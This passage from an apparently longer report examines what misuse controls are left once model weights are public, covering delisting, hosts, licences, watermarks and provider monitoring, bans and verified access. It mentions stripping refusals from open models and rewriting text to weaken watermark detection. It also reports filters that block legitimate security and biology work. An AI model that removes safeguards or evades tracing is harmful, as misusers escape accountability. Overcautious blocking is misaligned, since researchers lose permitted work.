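After the ban, someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find the re-uploaded models unless they already knew about the archive website. Kamachee and colleagues argue that even small obstacles like this matter because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. The researchers cite a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though anyone determined could still find a free copy.

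Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, its family of open image models, but not for version 1. When Kamachee and colleagues ran three searches for nudity on Civitai, they found 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,345 for version 1. Few people retrained version 2 to produce nudity, although they could have. They used version 1 instead, which was still available and already produced it. Taking down one model may likewise send people to the next easiest one, so takedowns should achieve most when the main sites act together.

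Delisting is much less effective against people with skill or patience. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the modified model to everyone. A hacking group needs only one copy, so delisting won't stop a group that already has one.

Delisting mainly makes it harder for casual users to find what skilled users have made. Building an adapter that reproduces a classmate's face, or removing the refusals from a very large model, takes some knowledge, but downloading the result takes almost none. Skilled users can still trade files in private groups, where fewer people will come across them.

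### Hosts that run the model

A third-party host receives every request, so it could restore nearly every misuse control the developer lost. But AWS and Google Cloud by default keep fewer records for open models than for the leading closed ones, and Microsoft makes filters optional on the open models it hosts.

A host can filter requests without keeping logs, but its investigators then couldn't look for patterns across requests and accounts, so they would have to wait for a complaint.

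There is little public evidence that hosts enforce their rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of operations they have banned, but no third-party host seems to do so. Some may routinely ban people without saying so, as many companies do with ordinary fraud. Hosts have less reason than developers to publicise bans, because customers often choose an open model to keep their data away from outsiders. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can also take the same model to another host, including a company like Abliteration that markets its lack of refusals as a feature.

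### Renting the hardware

A cloud company that only rents out processors seldom sees its customers' prompts, so it usually learns of misuse from a complaint. If a rented server starts probing a hospital's network, the hospital can look up which company owns the server's internet address and report the probing to that company, which can suspend the customer. This process is little use against a propagandist, who can copy an article off the rented server and post it from somewhere else.

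A complaint achieves more if the company knows its customer's real identity. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final version by January 2025, when the new administration revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. A 2021 order still required the department to write rules on identity checks, but it didn't itself require cloud companies to check anyone.

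Even if the department had adopted the proposal unchanged, it would have done little about downloaded models. The reporting duty covered training, so a foreign customer who rented a server to run GLM-5.3 would have had to prove their identity but wouldn't have triggered a report. Someone using a stolen identity or an American front company might have passed the identity check.

### A licence without a known violator

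Developers often publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. To enforce the licence, a developer has to learn of a violation, identify who is responsible, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification in different countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable.

Meta's experience with Llama shows that a licence can be hard to enforce even when the violator is known. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. But it couldn't take the model back, and as an American company it had little chance of making a Chinese military institute comply.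 Within days, Meta announced that it would relax the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors, which would have obeyed it.

The case came to light because the researchers published a paper describing their work, which a group that wanted to keep its work secret would not do.

Licences work better against businesses that have something to lose. In July 2025 Stability AI changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) says that the site had to stop offering Stability AI's core models in its online image generator to comply. Anyone running Stable Diffusion on their own computer could carry on as before. Hosts can also enforce licences selectively. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder of Hugging Face took down one such model partly because it broke the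 terms of the software it was built on, while similar models of Joe Biden remained.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

If nobody can watch a model being used, it might still be possible to recognise its output. A watermark is a hidden pattern that software adds to what a model produces. One common method for text uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red, and then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If a text has T words and G of them are green, the test score is

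z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

In ordinary writing about half the words are green by chance, and z is close to zero. If a watermarked text of 200 words has 140 green ones, z is about 5.7, and ordinary writing scores that high less than once in 100 million texts. If someone then replaces half the words, the 100 original words that remain include about 70 green ones and the 100 replacements about 50, so the green total falls to about 120 and z to 2.8. Ordinary writing scores that high about once in 430 texts, so a social network using this threshold would wrongly flag about 2,300 of every million ordinary posts. In practice rewriting lowers z even further, because changing one word also changes which words count as green after it.

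People who run a model locally can leave out or remove its watermark, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns. Even an intact watermark normally identifies the model, not the user, because everyone downloads the same file.

Fingerprints identify a model itself. For example, a developer can train its model to give a strange answer to a secret prompt. If a company's chatbot gives that answer, the chatbot probably runs on the model or a derivative of it. The developer can then check whether the company has broken the licence. Training the model further or merging it with another may erase the response. The test also requires access to the suspect model, so a developer can't use it to find a copy on a criminal's laptop.

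A simpler kind of fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. Civitai has one for every model, and the people who archived its deleted models used these hashes to help visitors find the disguised copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could use the same list to block those files. But unlike the fingerprints that platforms use for abuse images, this kind of hash changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so even compressing a model gives it a new hash.

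*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) suggests that sharing sites could require watermarks in the models people upload. This might help trace images made by people who use a model without changing it, as most casual users probably do. But someone who makes deepfake models for a living would have the motive and skill to remove the watermark.

### How much comes back

| Lost control | What others can restore | Whom it reaches |
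|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Hosts and cloud companies know who pays them | Their customers, unless they use false or stolen details |
| Monitoring and filters | Nearly all of it, if a host chooses | Users of hosts that filter and keep logs |
| Bans | A host or cloud company can close the account | The same customers, until they switch or download the weights |
| Patches and rollback | A host can update its own service | Everyone using that service |
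| Withdrawal | Sharing sites can delist a model but can't recall it | Mostly people without a copy or the skill to find one |
| Tracing misuse to a model | Watermarks and fingerprints, if nobody has altered them | Mostly careless users |

Nobody knows how many misusers of open models rely on hosts, so any overall figure for how many of them hosts can stop is a guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 out of 1,000 misusers use third-party hosts and 400 use their own hardware. If half of the 600 are on hosts that monitor, and those hosts catch half of the misusers on their services, they catch 150. If four in five of those 150 then move to a more lenient host or download the weights, only 30 of the original 1,000 give up.

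If every host monitored equally well, they would catch 300 people, who could then continue with the same model only by running it privately. If half of them can't or won't do that, 150 give up. That is five times as many as before, although the hosts catch only twice as many people. A few lenient hosts can therefore undo much of the others' work. The 400 people with their own hardware carry on whether or not every host monitors well.

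## What users gain when no provider is watching

People who run a model on their own machines escape the provider's controls whether or not they mean any harm. A hospital that runs a model on its own server doesn't have to worry that a provider will read its prompts or end the service. To find misuse, a provider has to examine conversations that mostly belong to people who aren't misusing the model, and its filters and bans can block those people by mistake.

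### Who can read a conversation

By default, Anthropic employees can't read the conversations the company retains from business customers using its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic says it logs every such access and that the reviewers can't alter the log.

The 30-day limit on these records does not apply when classifiers flag a business customer's chat as a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic then keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, so a chat flagged by mistake can be kept much longer than an ordinary one.

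Zero data retention removes most of the record of what users do, though filters still check each request. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that Anthropic can withdraw the temporary zero-retention option for Fable, for example in response to misuse. Even under zero retention, OpenAI scans the images customers upload and keeps suspected child sexual abuse material for staff to check. It can also end zero retention for a customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI must first give the customer written notice, which is fair but also warns anyone who is misusing the model.

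These contracts are for approved organisations. A freelance journalist with an ordinary Claude subscription can't get one.

Governments can also demand whatever a company stores. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two legal demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It received 20 demands for other kinds of records and provided data for seven. These are small numbers for such a large service, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the demands concerned journalists or activists. But a low average risk may not reassure someone whose freedom depends on a conversation staying secret.

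### Bans and blocks that hit the wrong people

On April 17, 2026, Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email mentioned a usage policy breach without specifying it, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. The accounts came back after 15 hours. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes the suspension to a mistake by Anthropic's automated safeguards. Belo's chief executive had complained publicly and the story had spread widely, so a company without an audience might have waited longer.

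Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous six months.

The reversals amount to only 0.4% of the bans, but the true error rate could be higher or lower. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to bots or professional fraudsters who never appeal, which would make the rate among real customers higher. Some people who lose an account unfairly don't appeal either. Some reversals may also be second chances that Anthropic gave to users who did break the rules.

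Filters cause a different problem for security researchers, who often need to attack a system to find out whether a repair works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for working attack code for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard service blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the model writes and documents the attack code. The request is worded identically in both cases, and the responses differ only because of what OpenAI knows about the person asking.

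Münch makes the same point from the customer's side in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*. His security firm studies how attackers exploit flaws, and Claude blocked this work by default until Anthropic verified the firm. Biologists faced similar blocks on Fable 5, and virologists and toxicologists still do.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objects that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of these filters. The company in effect decides what risk is acceptable for research teams around the world, with no real public oversight. The report also notes that the 30-day retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated.

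### Losing access because of a passport or a shareholder

Some customers lose access although nobody suspects them of anything. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it doesn't serve, such as China. RTÉ reports that the rule applies wherever the barred companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that the law in such places can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. That risk is real, but a subsidiary in Singapore that has done nothing wrong can't change who owns it.

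The same kind of rule can catch dissidents. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an Iranian activist who wanted to use Claude would need a VPN and a foreign phone number, the same tools that Iran's state propagandists used to register. The activist and the propagandists might look much alike to a system designed to detect evasion.

The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 went further, covering foreign nationals living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). When the models came back, Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

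A downloaded model would have kept working. For a business worried only about interruptions, an account with a second provider may be cheaper than running its own servers, though a government order could cover both providers.

### Hospitals, lawyers, sources and malware

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists privacy and offline use among the benefits of open weights. Some data must stay on site, and some places have no reliable internet.

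OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agreements under which American healthcare organisations can send them patient data, so hospitals don't always need a local model. But the agreements don't cover every feature. OpenAI's doesn't cover live web search, for example. A hospital that keeps everything on its own server doesn't have to check which features are covered.

Lawyers have a duty to keep clients' secrets, and they often use AI models through another company's product. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* lists the models and features in its legal AI service that handle client documents differently from its core product, and indicates whether they allow human review. A law firm has to follow the terms of both Harvey and the companies that supply its models.

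A journalist with leaked files mainly wants to avoid creating another copy that someone could demand or steal. Running a model locally achieves that. Police can still read anything saved on the laptop, but they have to seize it first, whereas a company might hand over its records without the journalist knowing.

Defenders who study live malware often work on a machine with no internet connection, so that the malware can't spread or contact its makers. They can't use a hosted model from such a machine. According to the framework, defenders who run open models on their own systems can also respond faster and depend less on a few providers.

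These users give up quality. A modest local model may be enough to summarise patient notes or sort leaked emails, but someone searching for unknown software flaws loses more by using a model that is several months behind.

### Monitoring without human readers

Providers can look for misuse without having staff read everyone's conversations, as Anthropic does when it uses Clio to group similar chats. The newer systems for business customers go further because the provider doesn't hold the records.

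Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Anthropic says customers wanted their own staff to review alerts because strict rules govern who may see legal, financial or drug-safety material. Customers can hold both the encryption keys and the logs. The system also helps customers by looking for signs that a thief is using their credentials.

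This is a good answer for a bank that objects to strangers reading its files. It doesn't help someone who objects to automated judgement, or the freelance journalist, who isn't an eligible customer. Anthropic's system isn't generally available yet.

Keeping users' text from the provider may also weaken detection. If Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, a customer who is misusing the model will receive the alerts about that misuse. Choosing eligible customers carefully reduces this risk, since a large bank, for example, is unlikely to be running a dating scam. OpenAI can act on alerts from its own version of the system, but its staff will find it harder to recognise a false alarm without seeing the text. A customer who wants to appeal may have to show OpenAI the material that the system was meant to keep private.

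Appeals correct many mistakes, but they are generally a weaker answer because they come after the damage. Anthropic lets individuals whose accounts it has banned for breaking the usage policy log in to export their data. But Belo's staff still lost 15 hours, and other users complained online that they had waited months for a reply.

### Showing a passport to get fewer refusals

Anthropic and OpenAI now both loosen their filters for security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and writing attack code, for up to 75 people in an organisation. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government. OpenAI's trusted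 access scheme, now called Daybreak, has a defensive level called Blue and a more permissive one called Red.

| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals can get | Defense Access only | Blue only |
| What individuals must provide | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their work | Identity verification, a paid plan and a physical security key |
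| Strongest models for individuals | Mythos 5.2, with filters adjusted for defensive work | GPT-6.2 Astra, but with its standard filters |
| Zero retention | Only for organisations that already have an exemption | Not included by default |
| Waiting time | Target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, which is running late | No published target |

These schemes address much of the complaint about blocked work for established security firms. Anthropic accepts evidence such as industry accreditation, and a firm waiting for a higher level can use a lower one in the meantime. Both companies warn that some legitimate requests will still fail.

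Independent researchers get less access, particularly at OpenAI. For individuals, OpenAI loosens the filters only on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, and individuals can't apply for Red. Daybreak also isn't available in every region. OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company has also admitted that it removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, and it made them reapply with no guarantee of success.

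Anthropic's scheme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so it doesn't help virologists. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Verified access makes the privacy problem worse for the people who use it. To get fewer refusals, a researcher gives the provider their name, an image of their face and usually 30 days of logs about unfixed flaws in somebody's systems. That is reasonable for many professionals but terrible for a dissident who wants to examine spyware found on their phone and has good reason to remain anonymous.

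### How much to observe, and for which harms

Suppose monitoring costs each user an amount I in lost privacy, a share p of users would cause harm, each of them would cause harm H, and monitoring prevents a share c of that harm. On a simple reckoning, monitoring is worthwhile if

p × c × H > I.

If one user in 10,000 is a fraudster, monitoring prevents 30% of the harm, and the average user would pay $1 a year to avoid being observed, then monitoring is worthwhile when each fraudster would otherwise do more than about $33,000 of damage a year. Some frauds exceed that threshold, though many petty ones don't. For mass murder, the share of offenders might be one user in 100 million, which raises the threshold to about $333 million, or 33 deaths at $10 million per life. An engineered epidemic could kill far more, so a severe enough harm can justify monitoring even when almost nobody would cause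 it.

The result depends heavily on c. If misusers can easily move to an equally useful local model, c might fall from 30% to 3%, which would raise both thresholds tenfold. As open models catch up, users of hosted services may therefore give up the same privacy for less protection.

Monitoring also harms some people much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Most people lose almost nothing when a classifier reads their recipes, while a dissident could go to prison if the wrong person obtained a log. Some people reject the calculation because they think other people's crimes don't justify taking away the right to a private conversation. Others would reply that banks already monitor every payment and most customers accept it, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and ideas they haven't yet decided to act on, which a list of payments reveals only indirectly.

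Providers already vary their rules with the severity of the harm, as in OpenAI's treatment of suspected child abuse images and Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models. These distinctions are sensible and suggest a narrower form of monitoring, in which automated systems look for a few grave harms and quickly delete everything else.

Monitoring for misuse is hard to confine to its original purpose. Once a company stores a conversation to look for weapons work, its fraud investigators may want to use it too, and a court can demand it for an unrelated case. Encryption keys held by the customer limit this more reliably than a policy promise, because the company can't read the text even if it changes the policy. So far, companies have designed that protection for organisations, and an individual who wants the same assurance has to run the model at home.
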